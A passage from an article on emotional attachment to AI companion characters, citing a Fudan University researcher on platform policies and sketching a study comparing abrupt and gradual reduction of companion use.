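Whether the user wants a weaker bond should therefore matter a lot. The woman with the virtual ex-boyfriend knew she was clinging to the past, and she might have accepted help to cut down gradually. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should offer ways to mourn, save memories and move characters instead of imposing outright bans. Moving a character would better suit users who want to keep their companion, since it may prolong a bond that others are trying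 to leave.

Researchers could start with volunteers who already want to cut down. Half could stop at once, while the others gradually reduced their conversations over two months, wrote down their own doubts about the companion and made regular plans with other people. Researchers would measure fusion, attachment and dependence separately, along with mood and sleep, for at least six months. They would need to let participants change their minds, since someone in Ruth's position might discover halfway through that the evenings with Otto had kept her steady at work.
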